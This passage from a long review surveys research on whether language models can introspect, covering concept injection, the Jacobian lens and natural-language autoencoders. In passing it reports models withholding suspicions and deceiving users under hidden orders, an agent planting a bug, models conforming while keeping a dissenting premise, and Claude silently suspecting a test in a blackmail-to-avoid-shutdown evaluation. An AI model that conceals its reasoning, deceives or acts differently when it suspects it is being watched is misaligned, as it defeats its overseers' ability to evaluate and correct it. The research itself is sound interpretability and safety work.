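Singh and colleagues then gave the models a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and favoured the answer that its activations had been altered. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result when given two answers, but also failed when given three. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be reacting to anything irregular, and that success with two answers is not evidence that they monitor their own states. They do not conclude that the models lack this ability, and they expect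 that training could teach them to distinguish altered activations from manipulated text.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that detecting an anomaly is compatible with introspection. If an anomaly exists only in the activations, and the report depends on it by an internal path, the report is grounded and internal under Lindsey's criteria. The reply succeeds for those two criteria because the text is the same in every trial, so an odd prompt cannot explain a correct report. It does not establish whether the model represents the anomaly as a fact about itself.

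A person can notice a state without knowing its source, as when their heart is racing and they can't tell whether to blame coffee or bad news. The prompt about an obsession presumably changes the model's activations too, so a model that reports a strange thought may be right about its state and wrong about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could genuinely monitor its states without knowing where they came from. But a model could also report a strange thought only because it read a strange instruction. Its answers in the gaslight trials fit either explanation, so the burden of proof remains on anyone who claims that it was monitoring itself.

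Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not tested whether their models can distinguish the two kinds of intervention. They claim only that a model can report interventions and carry information about the injected concept, not that it has second-order representations of its own states.

### Labels that the input gives away

Other researchers have looked for introspection by asking a model to classify its own activations, without changing them. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model reads short sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The researchers measure its activations along a chosen direction and label each sentence according to whether the result is high or low. They then show the model a series of labelled sentences and ask it to label new ones. Since the labels come from its activations, success seems to require access to them.

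Singh and colleagues point out that a model may also be able to work out the labels from the sentences alone. If activations along the direction are high for kind acts and low for cruel ones, the model can learn to sort sentences by kindness and ignore its activations. To test this, they scrambled the moral labels used to choose the direction. The new direction still gave every sentence a definite label, but the labels no longer matched an obvious difference in meaning. The models' accuracy fell close to the level they would have reached by always giving the more common answer.

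Another version of the task used the direction along which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent the input tokens before the first layer processes them. With the same number of examples, this classifier did at least as well as the model, although it had no access to later activations.

Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues of whether models can report a conflict between beliefs. For example, a prompt might claim that the capital of France is Rome, contradicting the model's knowledge that it is Paris. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly the activations favoured each city, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from examples. Singh and colleagues gave their classifier only the names "France" and "Rome", with no sign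 that the prompt contained a false claim.

| What had to be predicted | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B: strength of the stored fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B: strength of the false claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B: strength of the stored fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B: strength of the false claim | 42% | 50% |

The table shows that the names alone contain enough information to match the models' accuracy, perhaps because models hold firmer beliefs about things that appear often in their training text. The task therefore provides no evidence of privileged access. The classifier learned from more examples than the models saw, so the table does not show that it was the better learner.

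The scrambled labels are weaker evidence that models cannot read their own activations, because an arbitrary direction may correspond to nothing the network uses. Similarly, people who can report hunger could not report the average activity of a random set of their neurons. A fairer test would use a state that affects the model's behaviour but that an observer cannot infer from the input. Concept injection meets the second requirement, which is its main advantage over these tasks.

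### From a planted word to a train of thought

An injected concept may be unusually easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) adapted the task of Hahami and colleagues to nine sentences and gave it to versions of OLMo 3 32B from different stages of training. Their injections were four times as large as a typical activation. They also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

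| Stage of training | Accuracy of the classifier | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The model needed much more training to report the injection's location than the classifier needed to find it. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. An injection into one sentence evidently leaves traces at later positions just because of how the network is built. A model that learns to use such an obvious trace has learned to report something about its activations, but Rubin and colleagues argue that it need not have broader access to its own computation.

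Models also never encounter injections in ordinary training, so whatever detects them must have developed for another purpose. Lindsey suggests a mechanism that checks whether activations fit the rest of the context. It would detect "bread" because the conversation has nothing to do with bread. But the steps of ordinary reasoning do fit their context. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, a feature for sums ending in 5 fits the problem, so a mechanism that detects misfits should not respond to it. A model could therefore be excellent at noticing injected concepts and still be unable to report how it adds.

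The case of the disowned word is closer to ordinary thinking because Claude rejected "bread" without any injection. It apparently did so because the word did not match what it had been about to say. A mechanism that compares words with earlier intentions would be useful outside the laboratory, for instance when a user tries to get around a model's safeguards by writing part of its reply. But the comparison needs only the intended word or something like it, not the steps that led to the intention.

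Lindsey also got Claude to think about a concept silently without injecting it. He told Claude to copy out a sentence while either thinking about aquariums or not thinking about them. Claude's activations resembled the pattern for aquariums more than usual in both cases, but the resemblance was stronger when it was told to think about them. In Opus 4.1 the pattern had faded by the last layer, so Claude could hold the concept in its activations without being pushed to write it. This shows some control over an internal state, but it doesn't test self-report. If Lindsey had asked Claude what it was thinking about, Claude could have found the word "aquariums" in the instructions.

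To detect an injected concept, a model only has to notice that something does not belong. A report on a natural train of thought would have to pass a harder test, which Haiku's explanation of its sum still has to pass too. The explanation should change when researchers change the calculation but not the answer.

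## Representations that serve both silent reasoning and spoken report

Haiku probably misdescribed its sum because it had learned to add and to explain addition separately, and nothing connected the two skills. A model would be better able to explain itself if some of the internal states that carried steps of its reasoning were also the ones it drew on when asked about those steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence of such states in Claude. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

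### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so. At each position in the text, a model keeps a list of activations that every layer reads and adds to, and the final version of the list determines the next token. They measured how a small change to the list at a middle layer affects the final version, and recorded the results in a table called a Jacobian. If raising the third number at the middle layer by 0.01 raises the seventh number at the end by 0.02, the table's entry for that pair is 2.

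A Jacobian from a single text partly reflects the peculiarities of that text. The researchers therefore took the average over a thousand prompts, over every position *t* where a change could occur, and over every position *t*′ at or after *t* where it could have an effect:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

Here *h*_ℓ,*t* is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position *t*. The average includes later positions because a concept may influence a word that comes much later.

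To read the activations at a layer, the researchers multiply them by this average and then apply the model's own final step:

lens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ))

The function "norm" rescales the list, *W* converts it into a score for every token, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that such activations generally make the model more likely to say, now or later. Leaving out *J*_ℓ gives the logit lens, an older method that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used to find the hidden "yes" in their Qwen model. The two methods agree closely in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also gives readable output in the middle of the network. In roughly the first third, its output is mostly noise.

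The J-lens also assigns each token a direction in the activations, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than numbers in the activations, so a mixture of enough vectors could reproduce almost any activations. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding a small number of J-lens vectors in positive amounts. They usually allow no more than 25, which is about how many are active at once in the middle layers. J-space is a set of patterns, not a separate part of the network, and these patterns never account for more than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations.

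### Changing what Claude says it thought of

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared prominently in the J-lens just before the model answered "Soccer". The paper points out that J-space might still resemble a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

To test this, the researchers exchanged soccer and rugby inside the network. Let *V* hold the two J-lens vectors side by side, let *c* be the amounts of each in the activations *h*, and let σ exchange those amounts. The new activations are

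*h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

If the activations contained 8 units of soccer and 1 of rugby before the swap, they contain 1 of soccer and 8 of rugby after it, and everything outside the soccer and rugby directions stays the same. After the swap, Claude said it had thought of rugby.

The researchers chose J-lens vectors for their effect on output, so these vectors should affect what Claude says. Comparing them with the rest of a concept's representation is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues extracted a pattern for each concept in the same way as in the original injection experiments, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per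 cent for swapping the remainders. Even that small effect depended on J-space, because it disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values.

A swap might still only push the model towards a word, like the stimulation in Lindsey's "love" example. In another experiment, the researchers told Claude that they might have injected a thought, then wrote the start of its reply, which claimed that it had detected one. When they had injected nothing, the most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens had already shown "elephant" while Claude was reading the question, so even this apparently invented answer may have drawn on an internal state.

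When the researchers added the vector for "lightning" during the question, Claude named lightning as the injected thought but did not say the word earlier in its reply. The injection stopped before the reply began, so it could not keep pushing Claude towards the word. Across 100 concepts, Claude named the right one in most trials. The researchers had supplied the claim that Claude detected an injected thought, so the experiment tests whether Claude can name the concept, not whether it can notice an injection.

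Gurnee and colleagues also found part of the path from the injected concept to the report. They switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads that copy J-space patterns between positions most strongly and faithfully. Claude's rate of reporting the injected concept fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower the rate.

Experiments on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, also suggest that a J-lens vector represents more than a tendency to say a word. In *MicroLens* (2026), adding a logit-lens vector at the last token made the model favour the chosen word at least 90 per cent of the time from layers 6 to 8 onwards. J-lens vectors became that effective only at layers 22 to 30, near the end of the network, but they were better suited to changing a fact the model was using.

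### The same states in silent reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues had Claude complete a sentence about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, without naming the animal. This requires identifying the animal and then recalling its number of legs. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Making Claude more likely to say "ant" could not explain this change, because Claude never said the word.

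The researchers tried similar swaps on 50 questions that required an unspoken intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new step in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider", took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, such as "8", by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth. Claude evidently used the intermediate before it had computed the answer. If swapping the animals had changed the answer only because the vector for "spider" included some of the pattern for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

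The researchers also located the intermediates without the J-lens, to check that it was not finding only what it was designed to find. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the same thing in different ways, then split each pattern into a J-space part and a remainder, as before. The J-space parts held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping them redirected the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainders redirected it in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the change from re-entering J-space.

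Opus 4.5 took more than one hidden step to work out "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which has intermediate results of 21 and 42 and a correct answer of 49. The number 21 reached the top of the J-lens list about 71 per cent of the way through the network, 42 followed about 8 per cent further through the network, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. By replacing activations at various depths, the researchers found that each number affected the computation at about the depth where the J-lens had shown it.

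This calculation would be a good test of whether Opus can explain its own reasoning. Researchers could change 21 to 23 inside the network, which should change the answer to 53, and then ask Opus how it got that answer. If Opus mentioned 23, its explanation might be based on the altered step, although it could also have worked backwards from 53. An accurate explanation is possible because the steps appear in J-space, but Opus might still describe the textbook method instead.

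Other parts of a model can use the same J-space pattern for different purposes. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". But across sixteen kinds of question, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside J-space, or represent them in a form that the J-lens does not capture well.

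The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words Claude was about to say. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero, but Claude could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. It also did much better on mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps partly substituted for J-space.

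### Counting the characters in a line

In text with a fixed line width, a model has to keep track of each line's length to break it at about the same point as the earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude such a passage with three different tasks. They then repeated each task while swapping every J-space number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties.

| Task | Numbers in J-space | Normal result | Result after the swap |
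|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line at about the right point | Breaks it at the same point |
| Say how many characters a line has | At 20 positions in the text | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

A perfect swap would have changed 46 to 66. Claude may have had only an approximate count in J-space. In another experiment, the J-lens showed 39, 41 and 43 as well as "forty" for a line of 40 characters.

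The first-letter task shows that a number can enter J-space even when Claude won't say it. To answer "F", Claude has to work out the length, put it into words and find the first letter. Across eleven passages, Claude did all three tasks correctly nearly every time, and the swap again affected the two questions but not the line breaks.

The number that determines Claude's answer is therefore separate from the state that determines where the line breaks. Claude may already track the length outside J-space and copy it into J-space when a question requires it. Or the question may lead Claude to work out the length again in a different way.

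Gurnee and colleagues favour the first explanation, since they describe all three tasks as using the same underlying information. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the study, also favour it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe the same information as moving from automatic use to a form that Claude can report.

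Both explanations fit every result in the table. To distinguish them, researchers could alter the line length that Claude tracks outside J-space so that Claude breaks lines too late, then ask how long the line is. If the reported number changes too, the answer and the line break come from the same source. If only the line break moves, Claude produced the number separately.

The same uncertainty can arise with people. Someone who runs down a familiar staircase without looking can stop and count fourteen steps if asked. The count is correct, but it doesn't show what information guided their feet.

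Claude's answer, "46", described the text, which was what it had been asked about. Even if Claude copied the length it had been tracking, the answer would reveal only one quantity it used to break the line. To report the process, Claude would also have to say that it had compared this length with the lengths of earlier lines and judged whether the next word would fit.

A question can therefore create the state that a model then reports. If Haiku's addition was automatic, as Claude's line-breaking is, asking about it may have prompted a new explanation without giving Haiku access to the original calculation. Dehaene and Naccache similarly compare J-space with the limits of human introspection, citing choice blindness and the addition case. They add that this gap between what a model does and what it can report still needs better evidence.

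### Signs of self-monitoring

J-space exists before post-training, the later stages of training that turn a model into a chatbot, but post-training changes what appears in it. In one example, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain has gone. While the post-trained model was still reading the sentence, the J-lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". At the same point in the base model, which had no post-training, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels".

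Post-training also seems to add reactions to the model's own behaviour. When Sonnet 4.5 played another character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in J-space at the start of its turn. They did not appear when it spoke as Claude, or in the base model. These words could be a form of self-monitoring, but they also describe the conversation, which any reader could recognise as role play.

The researchers then tested whether the models reacted to something that did not appear in the conversation. They told the base and post-trained models to copy a sentence without thinking about a particular concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both models copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden concept usually appeared in J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared there in 93 per cent of trials with the post-trained model, compared with 17 per cent with the base model,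 and "damn" appeared in 82 per cent, compared with 30 per cent. None of these words appeared when the researchers told the models to think about the concept.

If "damn" is a response to the forbidden thought, the model has represented a fact about its own state that nobody could read in its output, which would be good evidence of a second-order representation. But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction alone might have produced the words. People have often written about how hard it is not to think of something, so a model could associate the instruction with failure without detecting its own failure. Researchers could check by removing the thought of the bridge from J-space while leaving the instruction in place. If "damn" still appeared, it would not be a response to the thought.

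Dehaene and Naccache distinguish two abilities. Global availability means a system can select a piece of information and use it flexibly for many purposes, including speech. Self-monitoring means it can gather information about itself and use that in its reasoning, for example to detect an error or judge what it knows. They consider the evidence for global availability clear but the signs of self-monitoring preliminary. They recommend testing whether J-space represents the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge.

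Such tests could determine whether a model's "I'm not sure" depends on its actual uncertainty. The spider experiment cannot, because "spider" describes an animal, not the model's thinking. A state can be available for both reasoning and report without being about the model. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether J-space patterns are second-order representations or just more accessible representations of the subject matter.

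When the researchers suppressed J-space, Claude's descriptions of its own experience became flatter and more mechanical, and so did its descriptions of what an imagined person was feeling. J-space therefore seems to support descriptions of experience in general, so its role in Claude's self-descriptions is not evidence that Claude is observing itself.

### What a model could report but leaves out

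J-space can also contain a reaction that the model never expresses. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply, choosing the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in J-space, much more than in the base model, yet Sonnet 4.5 argued for the rejected option in 88 per cent of cases. When the opening they wrote contained a factual error or gave someone else an implausible preference, Sonnet 4.5 argued for it only 3 per cent of the time.

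Opus 4.5 similarly did not mention its suspicion about fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. While Opus was reading them, the J-lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection", which suggests it had recognised an attempt to manipulate it. Its reply ignored the results and instead described made-up progress in interpretability.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) applied the J-lens to open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families during group discussions. Models that gave in to the majority still represented the premise of their original answer. A model's earlier reasoning can remain in its activations after its stated answer changes, so a sincere-sounding statement of agreement may leave out something the model could have reported.

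### Teaching a model what it would say if interrupted

If a model reasons with the same states it uses for reports, teaching it what to say about a situation might change how it acts in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers had Haiku 4.5 work on ten thousand tasks and stopped it partway through each one. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce suitable answers, they gave Haiku twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They removed the principles from the examples and trained Haiku to write the same answers without them. The training did not reward or correct Haiku's work on the tasks.

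Afterwards, the researchers tested the model without interrupting it. In one test, an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself, and Haiku had to write the progress report. In another, Haiku's instructions gave it a professional role with a hidden order to deceive the user. The researchers also repeated the tests after removing J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active during training. The table gives average dishonesty scores, from 0 (full disclosure or admission) to 1 (outright deception).

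| Version of Haiku 4.5 | Planted bug | Deceptive role |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original, with the words removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| After reflection training, with the words removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Training Haiku on what it would say made its uninterrupted behaviour more honest. In the planted-bug test, removing the words undid most of the improvement in the trained model but had no effect on the original one. This is good evidence that the improvement depended on the new J-space patterns. The evidence is weaker for deceptive roles, because removing the words also made the original model more dishonest and left much of the improvement in place.

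Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, liked the experiment but doubts that it supports this account of J-space in particular. He argues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that various theories of how language models work could have suggested the same training. For example, fine-tuning a model to write about honesty might make it more honest by changing the character it plays. The effect of removing the words helps answer this objection, but a change of character could also work through J-space.

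The training did not teach Haiku to observe its reasoning more accurately. Nobody checked the answers used for training against what Haiku had been thinking when the researchers stopped it, and those answers came from principles that Haiku had not been given during the task. If Haiku's statements about considering honesty became more accurate, it was because its reasoning changed to match them. A model's self-reports can become more accurate without the model getting better at introspection.

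### Results on open models

Anthropic shared a draft with Nanda, who tried to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They estimated the J-lens from 25 short texts because Anthropic had found that a small sample works nearly as well as a thousand texts. Swapping the item Qwen thought of had a weak but positive effect on its report. Telling Qwen what to hold in mind worked moderately well, and the experiments on intermediate steps in another language also worked.

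In the replication on Qwen, the experiments on planning rhymes and arithmetic failed. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. The intermediates and answers may have been too closely related, as with France and Paris, for the test to distinguish them. Nanda thinks that experimenter mistakes or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the other failures. The replication supports the existence of J-space patterns in another company's model more strongly than it supports the claim that the model reasons with them in the same way.

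Results from smaller models are mixed. In *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, the J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of a 34-layer Gemma model as it read about an animal that spins webs. The author did not alter the activations, so this example does not show that Gemma used the concept. *MicroLens* swapped facts in a Gemma model and found J-lens vectors much more effective for this than logit-lens vectors. A forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, describes an unsuccessful attempt on GPT-2, a much older and less capable model.

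In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) investigate why the J-lens works. They show mathematically that it favours what they call coherent features, which are roughly directions in which a small change to the activations grows strongly and consistently as the computation continues. In open models, the J-lens found such features better than standard methods did. The theory can account for some of Anthropic's results without assuming that J-space is a workspace, and Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether it is.

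### How much of the reasoning J-space reveals

Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness question whether the evidence supports the single system that the word "workspace" suggests. In their commentary, they accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a unified stream, in which each state helps determine the next and shared mechanisms control what enters.

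Claude's success in naming sports and injected concepts is some reason to trust its reports of other J-space contents if the same mechanisms make every J-space pattern reportable, but it is little evidence for them if each kind of concept becomes reportable through a separate mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues have not established what determines whether information enters J-space, so they cannot predict which of a model's computations it will be able to report.

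The J-lens approximates a complicated computation by its average response to small changes, and it sometimes gives lists of words that nobody can interpret. Most of the variance in a model's activations lies outside J-space, and a well-practised computation may never enter it. Something important may therefore be happening elsewhere even when the list is empty or reassuring.

The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", for instance, appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. The J-lens also does not show how the concepts on its list relate to one another. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", a researcher has to infer that eight is the number of legs a spider has. An explanation of reasoning has to state such connections, and the J-lens cannot show whether the model represents them in a form it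 can report.

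## Models trained to put activations into words

A model could write the connecting sentences that the Jacobian lens leaves out, but someone would have to check whether they were true. Several groups have looked for ways to check such sentences, so that they can train models to describe themselves accurately.

### Teaching a model to state its preferences

One way to know the right answer is to train it into the model. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing an apartment by its size and ceiling height, then asked the models to state the random weights each character gave to such features. Atkinson and colleagues later borrowed this design for their fictitious characters.

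In a second round of training, the researchers showed the models the right weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The table shows how closely the stated weights correlated with those implied by the models' choices.

| Source of the stated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no training on the characters | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
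| After further training on stating weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' guesses were almost useless, so common sense cannot explain the later reports. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80.

The second round also helped with 100 new characters, for whom the models had not been trained to have particular preferences. When GPT-4o chose cereals for Jean Valjean, it relied on its own idea of what he would like. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, because most of what we want a model to report was not trained into it by an experimenter. But common sense shapes these choices, so an outsider might guess the weights too, and the training may partly have taught the models how to express a preference as a number.

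Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training on choices may also have made the models tend to state the matching weights. Atkinson and colleagues later found evidence of a shared cause, which makes the reports look better grounded, at least in the open models they examined.

### Teaching a model to explain its own parts

Preferences are fairly simple to report. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked models harder questions, about features inside their own networks and the results of experiments on those networks. They used existing interpretability methods to get the correct answers. They also trained other models on the same answers, to test whether a model learns to explain itself better than others learn to explain it.

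In the first task, the explainer received the numbers for one direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go. It had to describe the kind of text that activates that direction, such as city names. The first column shows how well its descriptions of new features matched existing labels. The second shows how well its descriptions of whole activations predicted where similar activations would occur. Both scores are out of 100.

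| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B explained it. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24 to 66 per cent of its final scores, which were lower. But Llama-3-8B, a different model with similar activations, explained Llama-3.1-8B just as well as it explained itself. The advantage therefore seems to come from similarity between the models, as in Song, Mahowald and Hu's experiments with nearly identical models.

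The larger model was at a disadvantage partly because its activations are longer lists of numbers than the smaller model's, so it needed an extra layer to convert the smaller model's activations. When that layer started from random values, the score for whole activations was 12.6. The score rose to 33.8 when the layer had already been trained to match the two models' activations.

The other two tasks involved interventions on Qwen3-8B. In the first, the explainer had to predict what would happen to Qwen's completion of "Paris is the capital of" if researchers copied in activations from a sentence about Rome. After training, Qwen predicted the exact result 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 54.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. In the second, the explainer had to predict how Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. Qwen scored 83.4 per cent and Llama 58.1 per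 cent. Without training, Qwen scored 5.0 per cent on the first task and 8.9 per cent on the second.

Qwen could have produced the large gap on hints by working out its own answer to the question without the hint, rather than by learning to inspect how hints affect it. Working out its own answer would be self-simulation of the kind that Binder and colleagues proposed. That shortcut is less useful for predicting longer behaviour, and the models in *Would this change your answer?* had no advantage in predicting how they would respond in realistic conversations.

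### Teaching a model to notice an injection

Researchers also know the correct answer when they inject a concept into a model's activations, and training makes models much better at noticing these injections. Rivera and Africa, cited by Singh and colleagues, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and reported that it detected 95.5 per cent of injections with no false alarms. However, the training may have built a detector for this one task rather than improved an ability the model already had.

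Three of the researchers who found the general push towards "yes" in Llama-3.1-8B avoided yes-or-no questions in their later paper on training small models, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026). Rubin and colleagues report that such training can improve a model's ability to say which sentence someone altered. They also cite a result by Tang and colleagues that is more relevant to ordinary self-reports. A model can report an internal signal accurately by relying on something that merely accompanies it, but this is less likely if the model is trained on cases where researchers change the signal itself, as they do in the grounding test.

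### From an activation to text and back

All of these methods need a correct answer for every training example, and nobody has one for an ordinary thought. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without these answers. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In their autoencoder, the input is an activation and the code is a passage of English.

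The method uses the original model, whose weights stay fixed, and two copies that training changes:

1. The original processes some text, and the researchers record its list of activations *h* at one layer and position.
2. The first copy, called the verbalizer, receives *h* in place of one word in a fixed prompt. It does not see the text. It writes a description *z* of four or five short passages.
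3. The second copy, called the reconstructor, receives only *z* and produces a list of numbers *ĥ*.
4. The error is the squared distance between the two lists, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Training adjusts the reconstructor to make the error smaller and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error.

The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

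where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

When the researchers started with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. They therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read many passages and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained both copies on these summaries, which raised the score to 0.3 or 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of the summaries. The verbalizer therefore began by imitating Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about another model's thoughts, and only the later training tied its descriptions more closely to the activations.

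### A rhyme changed by editing its description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus's second line ended with "rabbit". Earlier work had shown that Haiku 3.5 internally represented the rhyming word before it began the second line. When the verbalizer read Opus's activations at the line break, it described a joke or rhyme about a rabbit.

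To test the description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and took the difference:

Δ = *ĥ*(edited) − *ĥ*(original)

They then added a scaled version of Δ to Claude's own activations at the line break. When the scale was large enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some lines came out garbled.

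The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the push may just have made Claude more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus usually gave an even number and did not mention the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description and pushed the activations to match, Opus gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. The effect was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce Opus's original behaviour through the public version of the model.

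In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that these edits show a causal connection between the state and the choice. But they point out that the edits may work like an added instruction stating that even numbers are penalised. The experiment does not show whether the original state was a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain output.

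### Suspicions that Claude left out

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to look for beliefs that the model did not state. One safety test checks whether Claude will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run Claude declined, and its written reasoning did not mention suspecting a test. But the verbalizer's description of Claude's activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

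The researchers then sampled 50 positions from each of many responses and counted a response as suspicious if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16 per cent on a test of whether Claude destroys files while coding, where Claude never said it suspected anything. The rate was 26 per cent for a well-known set of programming problems and below 1 per cent for real conversations. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5 per cent, and in seven of those ten Claude never voiced a suspicion.

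The researchers could not check Claude's belief directly, so they tested whether the rate changed when the belief should have changed. The rate rose when they pushed Claude's activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing how artificial the prompt looks would produce the same results. The verbalizer claimed that Claude had concluded the prompt was a test, which is different from noticing that it looks artificial.

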